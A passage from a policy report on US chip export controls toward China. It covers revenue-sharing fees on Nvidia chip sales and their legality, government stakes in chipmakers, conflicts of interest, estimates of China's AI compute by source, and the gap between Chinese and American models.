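This diversion hurts companies that the controls were not meant to affect. GlobalFoundries gave up on the most advanced chips in 2018 and does not need the machines that China cannot buy, but it competes with the factories that Chinese companies built instead. The MATCH Act's ban on immersion machines would slow those factories more directly than a tariff on their chips, but carmakers would probably pay more for chips that have no role in AI.

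## Governments that take a share of chip sales or finance them

Since August 2025, the United States has claimed part of the revenue from some of the chip sales to China that it licenses. It has also taken stakes in chipmakers, including Intel, and offered to help finance exports of American AI. The government can therefore earn money by relaxing its own export controls.

### Why a fee can distort a licence

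Suppose Nvidia applies to sell $1 billion of H200s in China. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 75% for the quarter to July 2026. If the H200 matches that average, the sale brings in $750 million more than the chips cost to make, and a 25% fee moves $250 million of that to the Treasury. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the fee on to Chinese customers, so the fee does not increase the country's total gain. If the sale would eventually do $800 million of harm to American security, the harm exceeds the gain with or without the fee.

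Officials may see it differently, because the $250 million arrives within months, while the harm would come years later, spread over many people, and nobody could trace it to one licence. Corporate tax already gives every government an interest in its exporters' profits, but a fee attaches a visible sum to each licensing decision.

Political credit can also give a government a motive to loosen export controls, apart from any fees, as when a Gulf state announces an investment pledge around the time chip exports to it are approved. Trade goals can do the same. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a former official from the first Trump and Biden administrations said that export controls would have to wait until the president had most of what he wanted on trade.

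### The 15% on the H20

In August 2025 President Trump agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China if the company gave the government 15% of the revenue from them. He said he wanted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to "pay us as a country something". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell, according to Fortune (2025). But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the government had only expressed an "expectation" of the money and had published no rule requiring it.

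The US government stood to receive little in the end, because Beijing told companies to stop buying the chip that same month. In its annual report, Nvidia put its H20 revenue under the new licences at about $60 million, so the US government's share would have been about $9 million.

### How the 25% on the H200 works

The administration gave the H200 fee a firmer legal form. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the BIS rule of January 2026 requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. When the chips enter the country, customs charges a 25% tariff, which Trump had imposed the day before the rule under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a law on imports that threaten national security. After the test, Nvidia can ship them to the licensed buyer.

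The tariff proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and public bodies. The Congressional Research Service doubted the tariff would apply to any chips except those bound for China or other foreign countries.

How much the tariff could raise depends on how many chips both governments let through. The table uses the reported price of $27,000 a chip and assumes that customs values the chips at that price:

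| Chips | Value | 25% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million | $92 billion | $23 billion |
| BIS had licensed 879,868 by 11 May 2026 | $24 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Nvidia's licensed sales in China, May to October 2026 | Under $3.3 billion | Under $0.83 billion |

The last row is the least exact. It combines the $2.4 billion that Nvidia booked in the quarter ending in October with sales from the previous quarter, which were less than 1% of the company's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. It excludes chips that have entered the United States but have not been sold. The tariff is due on those chips too, before Beijing decides whether to admit them, so Nvidia bears the risk of a refusal.

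The fee is too small to stop sales. On a $27,000 chip it comes to $6,750, which would leave Nvidia with about $13,500 after production costs, or half the price. A Chinese sale is therefore less profitable than an American one at the usual 75% margin, so while chips are scarce, Nvidia has a mild reason to serve other customers first.

### Is the fee legal?

Under the Export Control Reform Act, "no fee may be charged" in connection with an application for an export licence. The administration answers that BIS charges nothing and customs collects a tariff under a different law. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) calls this only a change in where the government collects the money. Vivian Dong works for a legal advocacy group that wants someone to sue, but the Congressional Research Service also thought the ban might cover a fee charged under another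 law, though it found no court decision on the point.

Section 232 only lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product, though the Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that this can include charging money. But most of these chips would not enter the United States if BIS did not require the test. The Congressional Research Service remarked that critics could describe the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". Defenders can reply that Nvidia could avoid the tariff by making the chips in America, but Fritz (2026), in *How the Trump Administration Found a Constitutional Workaround*, points out that no American factory can make the H200.

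The Constitution also forbids any tax on exports. It was doubtful that this ban applied to the H20, which did not have to pass through the United States. Routing the H200 through an American laboratory gave the administration an import to tax, but it also made the chips American exports. Courts allow a charge that pays for a government service if it roughly matches the cost of the service, but a tariff set at a quarter of the chip's value is unrelated to the cost of testing it.

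The objections look strong, but a court may never hear them. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, since they could lose their licences if they won. Dong suggests other plaintiffs, including cloud companies that might lose Chinese tenants, American customers whose orders are delayed, and states that tax Nvidia's profits. On her reasoning, Huawei and Cambricon have the simplest case, because the licences brought them a competitor. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records. A House bill, H.R. 6875, would bypass the dispute by requiring Congress to approve each licence.

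### Shares in Intel and others

Intel's deal used money that the government had already promised. The Biden administration had awarded the company up to $7.9 billion for factories, payable as it reached milestones such as finishing construction, and about $3.2 billion more for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the US government. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion. The Trump administration then offered to release the rest for a 9.9% stake in the company.

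*How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the terms of the government's stake. Intel received $5.7 billion at once and issued about 275 million shares. It set aside another 159 million to hand over as it earns the Secure Enclave money. The Commerce Department must generally vote as Intel's board recommends. The department also holds a warrant to buy up to 241 million more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if a condition tied to Intel's ownership of its factories is met.

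The deal also removed the milestones attached to the $5.7 billion. The government gave up its way to make Intel finish factories in return for shares, which is odd for a programme meant to increase American production.

By most measures the shares have been a good investment. The full 433 million were worth $61.7 billion at their peak on 30 June 2026 and $27.1 billion on 1 December, according to a Los Angeles Times opinion column, *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). Those values include shares that Intel had not yet handed over. The first 275 million and the 24 million that Intel released in the nine months to September were together worth about $19 billion in December.

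The terms of the deal are established, but how the government got the shares is in dispute. The evidence of a threat comes from Intel's notes of a call, as quoted by shareholders who are suing its directors. According to those notes, a Commerce Department lawyer warned against "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that refusing could have consequences he could not predict. The shareholders call this extortion. Intel says the deal was legal and aligns the government's interests with its own, and the Commerce Department says the CHIPS Act allows such transactions.

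The Intel shares are the US government's largest chip holding. By October 2026 the government had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants, worth about $30 billion, 14 of them in chips, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The smaller holdings include xLight, which makes lasers for chip production. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* also lists a stake of about 2% in GlobalFoundries.

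These shares give their owners different interests in export policy. GlobalFoundries competes with Chinese factories that make older chips, so its owners gain if Washington restricts sales of tools to those factories. Intel's owners would gain from more sales to China, and Trump has said the 25% arrangement would apply to Intel as well.

A government stake in Nvidia would create the clearest conflict of interest. Trump said in November 2026 that he would have "loved" one but worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading, and Semafor then reported that he was still considering it. If the government owned 10%, its share of the $500 million Nvidia would keep from the sale described above would be $50 million, a fifth of what the fee brings in. But the government would also profit from every other sale Nvidia made and from any rise in its share price, so good news about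 licences would benefit it before any chips shipped.

### Talks about owning part of the AI developers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the administration in 2025 that the government hold shares in AI companies, according to Mint's *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry*. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported in June 2026 that Bessent wanted to put any shares into "Trump Accounts", a new kind of investment account for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

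OpenAI then suggested that it and other leading American AI companies each give up 5% of their shares. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) valued OpenAI's 5% at $42.6 billion, nearly five times what the government committed to Intel. The plan might need an act of Congress, and Microsoft and Meta had shown no interest. Anthropic was not in talks about it, according to Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. The October list of government holdings described by Mint included chips, materials and quantum computing but no AI developers.

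The government already had power over the companies in the talks. That June it put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, which it lifted after negotiations, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model. Lutnick led the controls on Anthropic while he was arguing over where any shares should go. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company in that position offers shares freely. OpenAI is also one of the eight American companies that BIS lets buy chips for the UAE without a licence, so a 5% holding would make the government part-owner of a company it has exempted from that requirement.

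### Loans for exports

A government can also promote exports by lending to the buyer. In July 2025 Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which created a programme to export packages of chips, cloud services, models and security. Groups of companies propose the packages, and federal agencies can support them with loans, guarantees, share purchases and insurance. The Commerce Department runs the programme, so it promotes the kind of exports that its own bureau, BIS, licenses.

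A subsidised loan can outweigh a difference in chip prices. A country that borrows $100 million for ten years to buy an AI system would repay $15.6 million a year at 9% interest, but $11.7 million at a subsidised 3%, the same saving as a 25% discount. IFP's figures imply that Huawei's Ascend 910C costs about 16% more than Nvidia's H200 for the same processing speed. A loan like that from a Chinese state bank would more than make up the difference, and a matching American loan would restore Nvidia's price advantage.

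Little evidence so far suggests that American loans have changed who buys chips. The largest foreign customers are in the Gulf and did not need to borrow from Washington because they have sovereign wealth funds. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) lists six projects in which the US development bank had pledged to buy shares by 30 July 2026, all in critical minerals, energy and infrastructure. The tracker would not include ordinary loans.

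Nvidia's financing is far larger than the government's. In August 2026 it signed preliminary agreements with several large investors to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and it guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for OpenAI's data centres in Ohio. State loans are therefore more likely to matter in poorer countries, which private lenders consider risky.

China's state banks have long lent foreign telephone companies money to buy Huawei's network equipment. Similar loans for AI chips would have little effect while Huawei doesn't have enough chips even for its customers in China. If that shortage ended, the loans would help Huawei considerably in competing for foreign customers.

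### The Emirati purchase

The best-documented conflict of interest concerns the UAE. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, a group that included Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale, one of his largest sources of income in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. The United States widened the UAE's access to chips in May and November 2025 and again in July 2026.

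Those facts are established, but nobody has shown that the payment influenced the decisions. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, said that it "smells like it could be" an illegal pay-to-play scheme. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

Kessler could speak only for himself, and Emirati officials had taken their request straight to the White House. However, the UAE began lobbying for chips under President Biden, about two years before the purchase, and its help against Iran gave the administration another reason to agree. Saudi Arabia's Humain won permission for as many chips as G42 in November 2025, so the World Liberty purchase cannot fully explain G42's approval. But a president who receives $263 million from a buyer whose government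 wants something from him has a conflict of interest, whether or not he acts on it.

### Nvidia's contacts with officials

Nvidia had unusual access to the government while it was writing the H200 rules. Lutnick said that Trump and Huang had discussed the chip sales more than a dozen times, according to Asianet Newsable. In January 2026 Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told more than a dozen officials that he had just met Trump and that "He wants this to go fast", according to a Semafor report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Officials wanted sellers to check anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold to tens of thousands. Nvidia also objected to a rule requiring sellers to know who a buyer's cloud customers are.

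BIS replied that agencies routinely work with companies on licence conditions and that the State, Defense and Energy departments also approve the final versions. Officials did not drop their conditions immediately. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reports that, in early February, Washington had been ready to grant a licence for ByteDance for two weeks, but Nvidia had not yet accepted its customer checks. ByteDance later got its licence, but it is unclear whether Nvidia or the government gave way.

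In late summer 2025, Teter called Kessler to ask whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling. In the following weeks, BIS told its staff to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a rule it applied to no other company, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources. Late that year, the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its own work on the Megaspeed case.

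No published evidence shows that Teter asked for the restrictions, although the call and the restrictions happened close together. When staff forwarded an email from Teter, Kessler told them to handle the case by the book. Nvidia says it contacted officials to give them information and help stop smugglers.

Nvidia's credibility has suffered since then. On 1 December 2026 Huang told House lawmakers that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, after years of denials, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*. Two days later he told the Senate that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen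 Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia's board had forced Huang out in November and reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened. Trump owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, which the White House says outside managers control independently.

### Testing the defence

As supporters say, a fee gives the public a share of a sale that would otherwise benefit only Nvidia, though that share has so far been under $1 billion. The fee does not make the sale any safer. Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military when BIS approved 150,000 chips for it, and the tariff on those chips is 25%, the same as on chips for the carmaker Li Auto.

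Washington has restricted some chip sales that it could have charged for, which is evidence against the accusation that it will approve anything that raises money. By 11 May, BIS had not approved about 2.5 million of the chips that Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell, which would have brought in about $17 billion in tariffs. Some applications were still under review, but BIS had also cut Alibaba's order by more than 90%. Trump also excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from the arrangement, although they would have raised more money.

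The H200 decision also had a reason besides revenue. Trump judged the sales less risky because Huawei already offered AI systems with similar performance, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). The fee probably made it easier to approve a chip that the government had almost always refused until then, without determining how many could be sold.

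The argument that a shareholding can keep a strategic supplier alive only partly applies to Intel. Intel needed cash because it had missed the AI boom and its revenue was falling. But Congress had already provided the money, and the government could have released it sooner without taking shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that a government should be a neutral referee and cannot be one if it owns some of the teams. Nobody can yet test whether BIS favours companies the government partly owns, because the published H200 applications came from Nvidia and AMD, in which it has no stake.

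Huang mainly argues that exports keep foreign customers on American technology, while a ban would push China to build its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2026 that sales would instead help China's chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Both have commercial interests, since Huang wants the customers and Amodei competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use the chips. Beijing's import restrictions left Huang's argument largely untested in China. It is more persuasive in countries whose governments let companies choose their own suppliers.

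### China as owner, customer and regulator

The Chinese state has combined these roles for longer and on a larger scale. The Big Fund alone has raised about $95 billion, three times the total of the American deals. City governments own shares in chipmakers such as CXMT, state data centres have to buy Chinese chips, and the NDRC approves each purchase of H200s. The Wire China reported that China's national AI fund was close to investing in DeepSeek in 2026. If the fund invested, the state would own part of a company whose access to foreign chips it controls.

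Beijing has a reason to keep out foreign chips because they compete with companies it has invested in, while the American fee gives Washington a reason to approve exports. These incentives conflicted over the H200, and since a sale needs both governments' consent, Beijing's caution limited what Washington could earn.

Outsiders can also learn more about the American arrangements. A shareholder lawsuit revealed Intel's notes, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the H200 licences under a clause of the export-control law that allows disclosure in the national interest, as Freedom Bunker (2026) reported. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November 2026, have signalled that they want to investigate the government's shareholdings. However, this scrutiny comes after the licences are issued. For future decisions, the main legal protection is the export-control law's ban on fees,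 and no court has yet ruled on whether that ban covers the 25%.

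## How much compute China gets despite the controls

A fee on chip sales, a subsidised factory or a state-backed buyer weakens export controls only if China gains something that Washington was trying to deny it. Useful measures include how much compute Chinese organisations can use compared with American and world totals, what each side pays for a unit of compute, and how many months China's best models trail the leading American ones. State money can succeed by some of these measures but not others. For example, a government that pays three times the American price may get plenty of compute, but the controls have still cost it a great deal of money.

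### China's compute by source

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, is the most detailed public count. Aqib Zakaria added up legal imports, Chinese-designed chips, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and converted them all to H100 equivalents (H100e). The table compares his estimate with two others.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Estimator and date |
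|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk, April 2026 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk, April 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | ChinaTalk, April 2026 |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI, April 2026 |
| Rented chips | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk, April 2026 |
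| Rented chips | 1.2 million | – | ChinaTalk, November 2026 |
| All four sources | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | ChinaTalk, April 2026 |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that publish accounts. Nearly half of that compute comes from 1.5 million H20s. Measuring these chips in H100e understates their value for running trained models, which depends more on memory speed. The smuggling figure is much less certain. Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when US prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

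ChinaTalk's overall range is the sum of the four low ends and the four high ends, but all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the 90% range is closer to 2.2–4 million. However, rented compute could differ from ChinaTalk's estimate by much more than its range allows. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound is roughly the capacity that American cloud companies had left after serving American AI developers, so it limits how much Chinese companies could rent but isn't evidence that they rent that much.

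A day after Zakaria's article, his colleague Nick Corvino published an estimate based instead on how much compute China's AI companies would need for the models they train and run. He also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two had not compared numbers beforehand, but Corvino warned that both estimates could still be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Chinese officials publish their own totals, which cover only chips inside the country. They reported 788 exaflops of AI compute in June 2025, measured on 16-bit numbers, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, and an H100 does 989 trillion, so this is about 800,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech giving 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. On the same measure, that would be 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk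 counted inside China. It would also mean that China doubled its compute in six months, when the research firm IDC had projected growth of about a third, so officials may have changed what they count.

### Where the sources overlap

Chinese-designed chips can contain foreign-made parts. Huawei's Ascend chips supply about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in that row, and ChinaTalk's count implies that they needed 1.9 million processor dies. Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies could have supplied all of them, and the memory came largely from South Korea. An Ascend chip with smuggled memory therefore counts toward the domestic row, even though export controls failed to keep that memory out of China.

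Another problem is that rented chips can be counted twice. An Nvidia server that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia already counts towards Malaysia's imports, and perhaps towards an American cloud company's holdings, so adding ChinaTalk's figure for rented compute to a table of compute by country counts it again.

A rented chip is also worth less than an owned one because the customer can lose access to it. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Counting chips on a single day can also overstate a customer's compute, since a company that rents 10,000 chips for three months gets only a quarter of their annual capacity.

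Chinese companies now seem able to train large models on rented chips, although in April Zakaria thought network delays would prevent this. ChinaTalk's own November article counts rented clusters as a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. It cites Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models, and the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

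Estimates of China's total compute have risen since April. ChinaTalk's November model puts rented compute at about a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total of some 6 million H100e. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that IFP puts rented compute at nearly a quarter of the supply and smuggled chips at a further fifth. If the rented pool is 1.2 million H100e, IFP's share implies a total of about 5 million. Part of the increase since April comes from new chips and part from a new method, so neither total reliably measures growth.

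### China's share of the world total

At the time of ChinaTalk's April count, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide. China's 2.8 million was 14% of that. Without the rented chips it was 9%, close to the roughly 10% that Epoch AI estimated separately from customs records. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which is nearly as much as ChinaTalk counted for China without the rented chips.

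The American share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–24 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which uses Epoch AI's data. China has received 18% of the world's AI chips by number since 2022 but only about 10% of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American lead grew over this period even though China's state spending, procurement rules and smuggling also grew.

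Published estimates of the US lead over China in compute vary because they compare different things. Epoch AI's shares imply a ratio of 7 to 1 for compute delivered since 2022. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, starts from 6 to 1, which includes compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives roughly 16 to 1. Estimates of new compute in a single year can be even higher, because the chips the United States is buying now are far more powerful than its older stock.

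### The Institute for Progress scenarios for 2026

In October 2025, IFP estimated how much of 2026's new compute each country would get under different export policies. Its main assumptions were that US companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, that Chinese companies would produce 167,000, and that the United States would keep 75% of the American-designed chips that did not go to China. The ratio works out as:

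US advantage = 0.75 × (6.89 million − chips taken from other buyers) ÷ (167,000 + foreign chips China gets)

If factories can make extra chips for China, nobody else loses any, so nothing is subtracted. With no exports and no smuggling, the result is 5.17 million ÷ 167,000, or about 31.

| What China gets from abroad | B300-equivalents | US advantage if factories can add output | US advantage if output is fixed |
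|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips, 4% of US output | 276,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| B30As, 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.1 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| B30As, 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.0 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all US designers' planned output | 3.1 million | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

The 26% figure is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% figure assumes state-backed stockpiling, like Chinese factories' purchases of chipmaking tools in 2024. Smuggling 4% of American output cuts the American advantage by almost two-thirds because China makes so little itself.

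IFP revised its estimates in December 2025 to cover the H200. It put the US compute advantage over China at 21 to 49 times without exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times with unlimited H200 sales. The ranges are wide because Blackwell chips calculate much faster with 4-bit numbers, and IFP did not know how many developers would use them.

Neither kind of sale happened on the scale that IFP modelled. Trump refused to allow the B30A, and Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington licensed, so Nvidia probably sold no more than about 120,000 of them. The other assumptions held up unevenly:

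- Output was higher than IFP expected on both sides. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100e in 2026, some 40% more than IFP's forecast implied. It expects 880,000 from Huawei, against about 630,000 that IFP allowed for all Chinese designers.
- Smuggling was probably near IFP's 4%. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found a gap of at least $11 billion in 2026 trade records. The servers involved averaged $350,000–450,000 each. At $400,000 and eight chips a server, the gap is 220,000 chips. Some were ordinary servers, but the records also miss other routes.

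With these figures, and IFP's ratios for the designers that Epoch AI did not cover, IFP's formula gives the United States about 27 million H100e of new compute in 2026 and China about 2.3 million. The ratio is 12, almost exactly the result for banned exports with smuggling. This ratio leaves out rented chips. ChinaTalk found that sites in Johor and Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. Counting these as China's lowers the ratio to about 9. The ratio would be lower still if measured by 8-bit speed, because IFP and Epoch AI both count Nvidia's newest chips at their 4-bit speed here.

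### What a unit of compute costs

Chinese companies pay very different prices for the same computing work, depending on how they get it. Those that rent chips abroad pay about what other customers pay. For training, IFP estimates that a Chinese company would need roughly $150 million of H200s to match $100 million of the newer chips an American company can buy, though the two generations often cost about the same for running finished models. IFP assumed that Beijing would provide up to $15 billion to cover such differences.

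Matching the 4-bit computing power of $100 million of Nvidia B300s with Huawei's newest chips would cost about $340 million. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, and found that the B300 does 3.4 times as many 4-bit calculations per dollar. The two chips have the same memory speed per dollar, so for some uses the Ascend costs no more. The same B300s would cost $500–680 million if smuggled, at the asking prices of November 2026.

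Chinese chips have lost ground on this measure. Blablová and Rahman calculated that in 2022 Huawei's Ascend 910B and Nvidia's H100 offered the same 16-bit speed per dollar. The comparison with 2026 is imperfect because the number formats differ, but the decline is clear. State money can move the extra cost from a laboratory to the treasury, but China still pays it unless its factories become much better.

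The November 2026 rule on remote access closes the cheapest of these routes. Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips will have to replace them with smuggled chips, Ascends, or whatever H200s Beijing lets in, so additional compute should cost more, even if China's total keeps growing.

### How much state money paid for

State money can pay for the chip or for the factory that made it. The evidence on both is weakest where the amounts are largest:

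| Source | Share of ChinaTalk's April total | Who seems to have paid |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | 36% | Mostly private Chinese internet companies |
| Chinese-designed chips | 32% | The state, through factories, funds and procurement rules, as well as private designers |
| Legal imports | 16% | Mostly private companies, with an unknown share from state-funded data centres |
| Smuggled chips | 16% | Mostly private companies, as far as the known cases show |

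The rental market is the best-documented example of private demand. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes that company to be ByteDance. Bain Capital, an American investment firm, backs another big operator in Johor. Chinese state investors may have had a stake in a few operators, and an official could have encouraged a lease, but nothing published suggests that public money pays much of the rent.

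If every Chinese-designed chip counts as state-funded, the state's share of the total is about 32%. The share rises to 40% if a quarter of the legal and smuggled chips also went to publicly funded buyers, though that fraction is only a guess. The share falls to about 7% if TSMC made all the dies in Huawei's chips, because state-funded factories would then have contributed only to the smaller designers' products. Even 7% may be too high, because some of those designers also use foreign foundries. But the low figure understates the state's role in creating demand, since Huawei's sales depended partly on government orders.

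The best-supported estimate is that private buyers account for most of China's compute and state money for between a tenth and two-fifths. RAND likewise found that private companies drove most of the growth of Chinese AI. Three things could overturn the estimate. The pool of rented compute could be several times larger than assumed, which would shrink the state's share. The Ministry of State Security may have helped smugglers more than is documented. Many private buyers also took subsidies, cheap loans or state investment, so some of the money they spent may have been public.

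The state's share is rising. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. About 430,000 of the 2026 chips are of an older design and use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and another 80,000 are of the newest design and use smuggled memory. The remaining 990,000 or so, equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, use Chinese memory, and SMIC probably makes most of their processors.

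Beijing also reduced China's compute in 2026 by holding back H200s. If 600,000 are waiting in Hong Kong, they equal 600,000 H100e, more than Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese memory. In that case, state policy may have added nothing to China's total compute in the short run. Beijing is accepting that loss in the hope that China will not need foreign chips later.

### Did the controls cause the subsidies?

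China was already trying to build its own chip industry before the export controls that Jensen Huang and other critics say are pushing it to do so. The Big Fund and the aim of leading the chip industry by 2030 date from 2014, and Hefei began funding the memory maker CXMT in 2016. Blablová and Rahman note that a national AI plan in 2017 named hardware as one of China's weak points. Washington began tightening chip controls in 2018 and restricted AI chips in 2022.

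The Big Fund's second phase, which began in 2019, was 47% larger than its first, and the third, in 2024, was 69% larger than the second. If the third had also been 47% larger than the one before, it would have been about 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) smaller. That difference is a crude estimate of the extra response to the 2022 controls. It could be too low, because the second phase may have been a response to the 2018 measures. It could also be too high, because a fund's size depends on what its shareholders can afford and how many projects are ready for funding.

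The controls more clearly changed what Beijing pays for. RAND found that tension with the United States had turned Chinese AI policy towards self-reliance. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, to build an AI hardware and software system that China could control on its own. The AI fund of January 2025 and the November 2025 ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres are consistent with this shift.

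If US controls alone were driving the Chinese rules, Beijing should have relaxed those rules once Washington allowed H200 sales, but it tightened them. This fits two accounts. Supporters of controls can conclude that China wants its own chips whatever Washington does. Critics can reply that years of restrictions had taught Beijing not to rely on American permission, in which case the controls did cause the policy but lifting them could not undo it.

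Dates and totals cannot show how much the controls changed China's chip programme. An econometric test would compare firms or products affected by the controls with similar ones that were not, before and after October 2022, to see whether the first group gained more subsidies, patents or sales. The statistical work on Chinese chip subsidies addresses other questions. Goldberg and colleagues estimated production costs with wafer data that end in 2019, and the OECD tested how subsidies affected market share, not why governments paid them. The controls most likely enlarged and redirected an existing programme, but the size of that effect is still a guess.

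### The gap between the models

According to 80,000 Hours, which drew on dozens of tests, China's best models scored about as well in late 2026 as American models had six and a half months earlier. Hindustan Times also put the gap at around six months. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind.

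The gap looks smaller or larger on other measures. On Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026 (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). DeepSeek's R1 had come within five points of the top in February 2025. But a joint American and British assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, found it far weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks, which Arena's votes barely measure.

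The gap between Chinese and American AI models narrowed sharply in 2025, according to a report for the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. They did not, and the gap then stayed at around six months.

IFP has tried to connect this gap to compute. According to Heffernan, it found that a 16-fold American lead in training compute should put American models about 13 months ahead, and that distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a better one, cuts that time by about half. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute ratio would add a little over three months.

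The same relationship can be used to estimate roughly how much state money has helped. If China lost 32% of its compute, the American lead in compute would grow by a factor of about 1.5, equivalent to nearly two months of model progress. A 7% loss would be equivalent to about ten days, and a 40% loss to under two and a half months. Distillation might halve these times. The estimates treat all compute as equally useful for training, which overstates the value of Ascend chips, since Chinese laboratories have trained their best models mainly on Nvidia chips. State support for chips has therefore probably moved China's models forward by weeks rather than by a year.

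Rented chips matter more for models. ChinaTalk estimated that every ten percentage points of rented compute that the November rule blocks will delay China's growth in frontier compute by just over a month by the end of 2028. Blocking half would delay it by five to six months. Chinese models would be delayed by less, because labs could still copy methods and distil other models.

### Do the controls bind?

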